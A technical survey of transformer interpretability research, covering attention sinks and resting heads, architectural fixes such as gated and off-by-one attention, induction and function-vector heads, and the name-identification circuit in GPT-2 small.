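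To test whether the model needs the tags, the researchers removed half of its weights with three methods. The method that preserves low-rank parts of the weight matrices also preserved the sinks. All three compressed models performed similarly on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, but adding examples helped the model with intact sinks most. Tags could help a model keep such examples apart. However, the three methods also leave different weights in the rest of the model, and those differences could explain some or all of the advantage.

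## Models that let a head be silent without a resting token

If heads rest on a token because their attention weights must sum to one, they should stop doing so once a model relaxes that constraint. This prediction held for ReLU attention in toy tasks, and developers have since tried several other changes in language models. Some let the attention weights sum to less than one, while others leave the attention calculation unchanged and scale down the head's output. Attention to the first token usually drops sharply, but massive activations don't always shrink, and many heads still write very little.

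### An extra constant in the softmax

The simplest change adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. Evan Miller proposed it in a 2023 blog post, "Attention is off by one":

A_j = exp(s_j) / (1 + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

The 1 in the denominator acts like an additional token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one, and lowering all their scores by the same amount reduces every weight. If we lower the scores of the ten content tokens from the first worked example by 6, each scores −6 when there is no match, and together they get 0.024 of the attention. If one of them matches, it scores 4 and gets 0.98. These weights are the same as before, but the head no longer needs a first token to absorb the remaining attention.

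Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained two GPT-2 models that differed only in this constant. The first token received 46% of all attention with the ordinary softmax and 4% with the modified one. The change did not affect training stability or model quality.

However, the hidden states still contained extreme values in a few coordinates, which Kaul and colleagues trace to the optimizer. They measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. It was 140 in a model trained with Adam and about 3 in one trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. They designed a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients, so its rescaling no longer acts on individual coordinates of the model. Combining this variant with the modified softmax removed both the sink and the extreme values.

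Massive activations also persisted when Sun and colleagues gave each head an extra key and value fixed at zero, which is equivalent to adding 1 to the softmax denominator.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, studied a change that adds a sum-to-one constraint rather than relaxing one. Attention residuals replace the plain sum of layer outputs with a weighted average. The weights come from a second softmax, so even a layer with nothing to contribute receives some weight. When Llama-3.2-1B was given attention residuals and trained further, the sink at the start token became stronger and the largest activation rose from under 5 to as much as 28. Luo and colleagues then replaced both softmaxes with the off-by-one version and gave less weight to layers whose heads were mostly at rest. Across three models, this lowered the largest activation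 by 82% on average. Their measurements are hard to compare with others, since Mao and colleagues found activations of about 400 in the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B.

### Clipped softmax

In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues tried to remove extreme activations to make models easier to store at low precision. They argue that resting causes these activations. A softmax weight never reaches exactly zero, so when a head should write nothing, training keeps pushing its scores further apart. Layer normalization limits the size of the head's input, so the preceding MLP has to produce ever larger values.

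Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

A = clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(s) + γ, 0, 1), with ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0

If ζ is 1 and γ is −0.03, every weight below 0.03/1.03, or about 0.029, becomes exactly zero and stops producing a gradient. The researchers trained BERT on texts of at most 128 tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each about 0.008, which the clipping reduces to zero, so the head can output nothing without favoring any token.

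| Setting | Largest activation | Perplexity | Perplexity with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| γ = −0.003 | 688 | 4.46 | 636 |
| γ = −0.03 | 20 | 4.41 | 4.55 |
| ζ = 1.03, γ = 0 | 741 | 4.49 | 1,469 |

The setting in the last row allows weights of exactly one but not exactly zero, and it didn't help. The weaker setting of γ barely helped, possibly because its cutoff of 0.003 is below the weight each of 128 tokens would get if attention were spread evenly.

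These results may be compatible with those of Kaul and colleagues. The off-by-one softmax also never gives a weight of exactly zero, so by Bondarenko and colleagues' argument, some pressure toward large activations would remain. The optimizer may determine whether that pressure concentrates them in a few coordinates.

### A learned sink score

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b replace Miller's constant with a number that each head learns. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's post and the study by Xiao and colleagues that named attention sinks. If b is the head's sink score, the weights are

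A_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

Miller's version is the special case b = 0. The sink score has no value vector, so attention that goes to it adds exactly nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* shows that the share left for real tokens has the form of a gate. Let L be the logarithm of exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n). Then

1 − A_sink = exp(L) / (exp(L) + exp(b)) = σ(L − b)

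where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. The head works when the combined score of the real tokens exceeds b and rests when it is well below b. With ten tokens at a score of 0 and b = 6, L is 2.3 and the share is σ(−3.7), or 0.024, as in the example with a first token.

The replacement is based on the assumption that the first token's value contributes nothing in models with ordinary attention. The paper tested this by setting that value to zero in such models, and the loss of performance was negligible. This is a more direct test of the no-op account than the experiments on Llama 2's massive activations.

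The attention maps of gpt-oss show no sink at the first token. To compare quality, the paper trained models of three sizes with ordinary attention, a learned sink score, or an output gate. The table gives their average scores on ten benchmarks:

| Parameters | Ordinary softmax | Learned sink score | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.54 | 40.31 | 40.43 |
| 1 billion | 42.59 | 43.27 | 42.69 |
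| 2 billion | 45.46 | 46.35 | 46.30 |

Both changes helped at every size, but by less than one point. The paper suggests that the sink makes ordinary models less flexible, because queries have to stay close to the first token's key while other keys have to stay away from it. The evidence is a set of two-dimensional projections of queries and keys, which can hide a lot of structure.

### A gate on the head's output

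A gate leaves the softmax unchanged and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. Bondarenko and colleagues tried this in 2023, with a gate of only 65 parameters per head in BERT. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested many versions at a much larger scale. In the simplest, the head at position i writes

h_i = σ(w · x_i) Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

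where w is a learned vector and x_i is the normalized residual-stream vector of the current token. Another version has a separate gate for each of the head's 128 dimensions. The researchers, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
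|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the output, one per dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

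The last row is the best control because its gate has as many parameters as the one in the second row and reads the same input, but can't close. The sink remains almost as strong as without a gate. Most of the sink also remains with a gate shared by all heads, which can't silence one head while another stays active, and with a gate that ignores the input, which can't silence a head only at some positions.

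Gating the values fails to remove the sink for a different reason. The gate depends on the source token, so it can shorten a token's value for all later positions but not for just one of them. When the head has nothing to write at a position, it still has to attend to a token with a short value. Massive activations nearly disappeared in this version even though the sink remained, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations.

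The attention weights still sum to one in all these models, so that constraint alone doesn't produce a sink. Heads seem to develop a sink when they sometimes have to write nothing and can do so only through their attention pattern.

The gain in quality has other causes. W_V and W_O normally act as a single linear map, and a gate between them makes the map nonlinear. Normalizing each head's output, with no gate, lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.847, which is about two-thirds of the improvement from the best gate. The gate also made training more stable. At one high learning rate, a model with 1.7 billion parameters failed to train without the gate but improved with it.

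Gates also affect circuit analysis. A single gate per head only rescales the output, so W_OV still describes what the head copies. With one gate per dimension, W_OV becomes W_O diag(g_i) W_V, where g_i lists the gates at position i. The head can copy different information from the same source token to two positions that attend to it equally. Researchers can therefore no longer read its OV circuit from the weights alone.

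### Recognizing a resting head

Under the first-token rule, almost no heads in gpt-oss would count as resting, because the rule is based on attention to a real token. The equivalent measure in gpt-oss is the weight on the sink score, which is one minus the sum of the weights on real tokens. In a gated model, a resting head has a gate close to zero.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* averages these measures over many tokens in three models: Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary attention, gpt-oss-20b with sink scores, and Qwen3-Next with output gates. In all three, some heads are consistently active while many others have very low averages, so heads rest even in models that don't need a resting token. The researchers also added a training penalty for using heads unevenly, which raised the average benchmark score in all nine comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.40 points. Some of the resting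 in ordinary training may therefore waste capacity.

The heads in DeepSeek-V4 (2026) have learned sink scores, but the first token can still receive substantial attention, for reasons that are unclear. One possibility is that a sink score is the same at every position, whereas the first token's score depends on the query, so a head that needs a higher threshold at some positions could get it from the first token. Certain MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium quiet a head in a similar way, by raising the first token's score. Another possibility is that the first token supplies a useful constant.

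For such models, the paper suggests adding the attention on any resting tokens to the weight on the sink score. A head in a gated model can also put attention on a resting token. If its gate is at 0.5 and 90% of its attention goes to a token with a value near zero, the head writes only 0.05 times the average of the other tokens' values, although it would look half active from the gate alone.

### Long contexts

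Qiu and colleagues also tested whether removing the sink helps with long texts. After training on 32,000-token texts, the gated model scored 79.8 on a long-context benchmark at that length and the ordinary model 79.5, so the sink apparently did little harm there. They then stretched both models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the changed encoding, but they have no rigorous explanation.

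In September 2026, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin proposed testing Kimi K3, a model with gated attention and a window of one million tokens, on much longer texts (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). They have so far published only this plan, along with results from models of about a million parameters on texts of 96 to 768 tokens.

In these small models, adding a gate lowered attention to the first token from 0.316 to 0.261. This result is inconclusive because the ordinary model varied by more than that across three training runs (0.455, 0.089 and 0.405). The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model, so the gates had not learned to close in 1,500 training steps. The largest activations still fell by about half, from 74.9 to 36.2.

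A second, more informative experiment required the models to find a planted item and also predict every token along the way. When Rizwan and colleagues removed the second requirement, attention to the first token in the ordinary model fell to 0.049 and varied little between runs. Most positions then had no effect on the loss, so a head could write anything there without harm. This supports the view that sinks arise because heads have to avoid unhelpful output. But both versions found the item only about a third of the time, and picking one of the four planted items at random would have been right 25% of the time.

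### Sinks in weight-sparse transformers

A learned sink score might also make circuits easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They gave some of the models a learned sink score in each head and found that this led to "cleaner attention circuits" with little effect on the loss.

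Their clearest circuit comes from a model without sink scores. It determines whether a string that began with a single or double quote should end with the same kind:

1. The first MLP writes two signals at the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote.
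3. The head copies the second signal to the last token, where its sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The whole circuit has nine connections, and its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit also suggests why this head may not need a sink. If a text contains no quotes, the value signal should be close to zero at every token, so the head would write little wherever it attended. An induction head can't stay silent this way, because it needs a substantial value for any token it might have to copy.

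Another model uses a sink score to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. A head in layer 2 attends evenly to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. In a flat list, the resulting scores for real tokens are far below the head's sink score, so the head rests. In a nested list, they are far above it, and the head raises the logit of the double bracket. For example, with a sink score of 5, real tokens receive σ(−4), or 0.018, of the attention when their combined score is 1, and 0.982 when it is 9. The sink score that sets this threshold is a single number in the weights. In an ordinary model, a researcher would have to reconstruct the threshold from the first token's key and every component that shapes that key.

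Gao and colleagues tested predictions from this explanation. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat, and it did. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list made the model classify the list as nested. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar average.

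Most of this legibility probably comes from the sparse weights rather than the sink score, since the quote circuit is simpler and has no sink. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, while a sink score adds only one number per head.

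## Induction heads in larger language models

Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads in a two-layer model from its weights. This is impractical in large models with MLPs, so in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues defined the heads by their behavior instead. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. Later work supports a large role for induction heads in small models, but suggests that other heads matter more when a large model learns a task from a few examples.

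### The prefix-matching score

By this definition, when a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The tokens are random, as in the earlier test by Elhage and colleagues, so ordinary word patterns can't explain the behavior.

Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times. Later studies often use only two copies. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) places N = 50 random tokens after a start token, repeats them, and calculates

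PM = (A_(N+1, 2) + A_(N+2, 3) + … + A_(2N−1, N)) / (N − 1)

where A_(t, j) is the attention from position t to position j, and the start token is at position 0. The token at position N + 1, for example, is the same as the one at position 1, so an induction head should attend to position 2. A perfect head scores 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.013.

In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and some score as high as 0.98, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). That study did not measure copying, and a high prefix-matching score alone doesn't prove that a head performs induction. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they attend to.

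### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the larger ones had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

In models with at least two layers, this difference grew abruptly within the first few billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

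The changes in individual predictions also fit induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the improvement. The researchers had only about 15 saved versions of each larger model, which makes the shared timing weaker evidence. They also point out that models might learn composition in general during this period, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once.

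### Smeared keys and ablations

To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. Each head mixed the key at every position with the key before it:

k′_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

where s is a trained number between 0 and 1. If s is close to 0, the key at "Potter" is essentially the key of "Harry", so the head no longer needs a previous-token head. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement too, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This also weakens the alternative explanation for small models, since a one-layer model has no earlier heads to compose with.

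The most direct evidence comes from ablations that set one head's output to zero while keeping all attention patterns from the normal run. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing a head of another kind usually increased the measured in-context learning, apparently because it worsened ordinary predictions and so left more for the context to improve.

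The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because an MLP can react to a missing head in ways that don't reflect the head's normal contribution. The researchers did not run ablations on the larger models. They estimate that the cost of testing every head grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times as large costs about 10,000 times as much to test. They rated their own evidence as follows:

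| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The case for induction heads in large models therefore depends partly on extrapolation from smaller ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) makes this extrapolation more plausible. It finds that in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the components behind several abilities emerge after similar numbers of training tokens, although different heads may later take over the same function. But this doesn't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from induction.

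The measure, which compares the loss at tokens 50 and 500, is also a problem. After the abrupt change, the difference in loss was about 0.4 nats in every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which this comparison can't detect. The difference also stayed constant for the rest of training, though the mechanisms behind it may have changed.

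### Matches longer than one token

Later tests showed that induction heads use more information than the standard account suggests. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer model, the simple two-head account recovered only about a third of the induction heads' effect on the loss.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also tests a hypothesis that divides positions into those where the previous-token head behaves typically and those where it doesn't, such as after "a" or certain quotation marks. The hypothesis treats all positions within each group as interchangeable. It recovered 89%, close to the 91% recovered by the least restrictive hypothesis. The researchers report a lower share over all tokens than over those they selected for the test.

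In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports that he and his colleagues replaced an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule that attended to the first token and to exact matches of the current token. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference between the intact model and one without the head. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

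Oskin found the same preference in Mistral-7B, a much larger model. A position following a two-token match receives more than twice as much attention as one following a one-token match, and a position following a three-token match receives still more. This makes sense for prediction, because "of the" is a better guide to the next token than "the" alone.

### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

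"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Australia:", a model should answer "Canberra". It can't get this answer by copying the token that followed an earlier "Australia", because "Australia" appears only once in the prompt.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found heads whose outputs carry a representation of the task. Adding these outputs to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task. In GPT-J, the most influential heads attend to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would, but several of them don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

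Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They calculated a head's function-vector score in three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Insert the average output into the run on the shuffled prompt and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

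They then took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the scores were related.

This correlation affects the ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell more than when they removed random heads. Earlier researchers had taken such results as evidence that induction drives few-shot learning. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, both types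 mattered about equally.

The results differed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gain between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. This adds causal evidence, missing in 2022, that induction heads help larger models use long contexts. The two studies measure different abilities, so they disagree less than they seem to.

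The experiment can't fully separate the two mechanisms because some heads score highly on both measures. When those heads are kept, it is unclear which of their two behaviors the model needs. Removing heads after training also doesn't show whether induction was necessary during training.

In the Pythia models, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after about 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had first behaved like induction heads and then lost that behavior, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads combine induction with something else, but this fits less well with the finding that function-vector heads with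 low induction scores still matter.

### Off-by-one addition

Some heads are arranged like an induction circuit but carry a function instead of a token. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found them with prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where each answer is one too high and the expected answer is therefore 7. All six models they tested learned this rule to some extent, and did better with more examples. The correct answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't have copied it.

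The main analysis used Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google. Ye and colleagues ran it on an off-by-one prompt and on the same prompt with ordinary sums. They then replaced one head's output in the off-by-one run with its output from the ordinary run, and let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the final logits or another head's values. This method is called path patching. If F is the logit of the ordinary answer (6) minus that of the off-by-one answer (7), the effect of a replacement is

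r = (F_patched − F_off-by-one) / (F_off-by-one − F_ordinary)

A value of 0 means no effect, and −100% means that the model has fully returned to ordinary addition. The results led to the following account:

1. At "=" in an example such as "1+1=3", the model has already prepared the ordinary answer, 2.
2. At the answer, 3, previous-token heads attend back to "=" and record the discrepancy.
3. At the last "=" of the prompt, six "function induction" heads attend to the answers in the examples and write the rule "add one".
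4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with other information to produce the answer.

The second and third steps correspond to the two heads of an ordinary induction circuit. With 16 examples, the model answered 86% of off-by-one problems correctly. Replacing the outputs of the six heads with those from ordinary addition reduced accuracy to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

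The rule is split across several heads. The researchers added each head's output to a simple prompt in which the model would normally repeat a digit x. One head raised the logit of x + 1, another raised the logits of all digits above x, and others lowered the logit of x or x − 1. Nine heads together, including three with weaker effects, produced the complete rule.

The six heads also help with other tasks, such as shifting letters in a cipher. In base-8 addition, they help the model add 2 to the base-10 sum. But the model often fails to make this correction when needed, so it has not fully learned when to apply it.

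In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the ten strongest function-vector heads are all before layer 20, so a search for the strongest function-vector heads would miss them. Ye and colleagues suggest that these later heads are a late form of the same general mechanism, which appears only when a task has a second step.

The ablations are strong evidence that these heads matter, but the details are less certain. The researchers searched for the circuit using four-example prompts, which the model answered correctly only 33% of the time. They acknowledge that the circuit doesn't fully reproduce the model's behavior, and they did not analyze the heads' QK and OV circuits or the role of the MLPs.

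Many heads in the circuit also attend to the start token, mostly at positions that don't affect the answer. Ye and colleagues interpret this as resting, based on earlier research rather than on measurements of the value vectors. In Llama 2, two of the heads attend heavily to the first line break instead, which fits the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found there. It is less clear whether the heads in the last two layers are resting, because they divide their attention between the start token and the current token throughout the prompt. Attention to the start token could reduce their output without eliminating it.

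### What induction heads do when nothing repeats

On text without repeats, induction heads mostly attend to the first token. The evidence is most direct in two-layer models, where Scherlis's simple rule includes the first token as the default. The evidence in Llama-3-8B is indirect. About 31 of its 1,024 heads have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and only about 10 heads in the model fail the first-token rule of Gu and colleagues. So at least about 20 of the induction heads must also give the first token over 30% of their attention on ordinary text. These counts don't show that the heads write little to the residual stream.

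Researchers have to account for the default when they test for induction. The prefix-matching score leaves out the first copy of the random sequence, where the head has nothing to match and should rest. Olsson and colleagues also report that without a start token, some heads that match prefixes in real text got unusually low scores. They don't explain why. A likely reason is that heads in earlier layers, without their usual resting token, write unhelpful information that disturbs the induction head's queries and keys. In Gemma 7B, removing the start token did change representations throughout the model. Losing a resting token can't directly take attention away from a match, because removing a token from the softmax raises the weights on all the others.

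The test sequences that Yin and Steinhardt describe have no start token, and neither do those in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), which repeats 1,000 common tokens. The resulting scores could therefore underestimate some heads, especially in models whose heads rest specifically on the start token.

The score can also overstate how often a head works on ordinary text, because almost every match in a repeated sequence is longer than one token. Suppose a head gives the start token an attention score of 6, a one-token match 5.5, a longer match 10 and everything else 0. In the test with 50 random tokens, only the first of the 49 counted positions has a one-token match. The head gives that match 0.35 of its attention and later matches about 0.98, for an average of 0.97. In ordinary text, where many matches are one token long, the same head would often give more attention to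 the start token than to the match.

It is less clear why training produces this default. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) trained small transformers on an induction task and found an attention sink with softmax attention but not with sigmoid or linear attention. They also proved that in a simplified softmax model, training moves all attention to one token even when spreading it would work equally well. Tokens with more useful values gain attention, and training then improves those values faster. This can explain why attention becomes concentrated, but not why heads rest, because the token that receives all the attention in the proof has the most useful value, while a resting token's value is close to zero.

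The default token might also affect an induction head's predictions. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) constructs a transformer in which attention to the start token makes predictions less extreme. For example, suppose the next token can only be B or C, and B has followed the current token all three times so far. A head that attends only to these matches would predict B with certainty. If it gives a quarter of its attention to a start token whose value favors B and C equally, it predicts B with a probability of 87.5%. This is the same as adding half an occurrence of each to the counts. The construction shows that an induction head could use its default token in this way, but not that heads in large language models do.

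## Completing a sentence with the right name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this prediction to 26 attention heads. Some are induction heads, which here supply the position of a name rather than the next word. Another, head 10.7, lowers the probability of the correct answer. Later research explained most of what this head does on ordinary text, so it is a good test of how resting affects ablation results.

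### The task

In the example, "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" is the subject. A simple algorithm gets the right answer by finding all the names, discarding any that appear twice, and outputting the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the subject. This logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the subject. The correct name scored higher than the subject in 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because it requires the correct name to outscore every other token.

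### Path patching

Replacing a head's output changes the input of every later component, so it doesn't show which of them matter. Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which Ye and colleagues later used on off-by-one addition, to measure a head's effect on one receiver at a time:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". Save the outputs of all heads.
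2. Run the original prompt again, but give the head under study its output from the other prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, so that the change can't travel through them. The MLPs respond normally.
3. Record the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.

A large fall in the logit difference means that the head sends the receiver information needed for the task. The researchers started with the logits as the receiver, then used the heads they found as receivers, working back toward the input. The table follows the computation forward. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

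| Class | Heads | Where they attend (QK circuit) | What they write (OV circuit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the "John" before it | That the preceding token was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | The position of the first "John" |
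| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | A signal that steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | A higher logit for the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | From the final "to" to the names, in varying proportions | Mostly the same as name movers |
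| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | A lower logit for the name they attend to |

### Finding the repeated name

The model detects the repetition of "John" in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Previous-token heads and induction heads also detect it through K-composition, as in the two-layer models. The previous-token heads mark "went" as following "John", and the induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went".

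An induction head would normally raise the logit of "went". In this circuit, its output matters because it also depends on where the first "John" was. To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from other prompts. Changing the position of the first "John" lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as making the same replacement in the S-inhibition heads. Using a different name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs.

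The evidence for where these heads attend is stronger than the evidence for what they write. On repeated random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend strongly to the earlier copy of the current token, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 behave like ordinary induction heads. But the researchers did not check the weights to confirm that the duplicate-token heads' OV circuits copy positions, or work out how induction heads produce the position signal.

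### Steering attention away from the subject

At the final "to", the four S-inhibition heads place an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Their OV circuits copy what earlier heads wrote there (V-composition). The result then enters the name movers' queries (Q-composition) and lowers those heads' attention to the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated them by taking the heads' outputs from prompts with different names, a different order of names, or both:

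| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The logit difference is approximately 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The position signal therefore has a larger effect than the name signal. It seems to encode relative position, since adding text before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57.

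### Name movers, backups and negative heads

On average, 0.59 of the name movers' attention goes to the correct name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. The name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

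Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues chose eight of these heads as backup name movers. Four already behaved much like name movers before the removal, but the other four varied. Head 9.7, for example, attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The researchers suspected that this redundancy comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

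The two negative heads attend to the correct name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the loss from confident mistakes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over prompts that had three unrelated names. They calculated a separate average for each template and token position, which kept grammatical information but removed the identity of the repeated name. They also left the circuit's heads active only at the positions where the circuit uses them. They had tried setting outputs to zero, but the results were noisy.

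*Faithfulness* measures whether the circuit alone performs like the whole model. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, 87% of the model's 3.56. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. This suggests that faithfulness is a weak test, since a circuit can leave out both heads that help and heads that hurt and still match the model.

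*Completeness* requires the circuit to keep behaving like the model when the same heads are removed from both. If a model used two identical mechanisms in parallel, a circuit containing only one would be faithful but incomplete. The circuit's and model's scores stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or entire classes. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal separated the scores by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets contained heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from different classes. The circuit therefore misses something important, and its simpler version did about as badly in this search.

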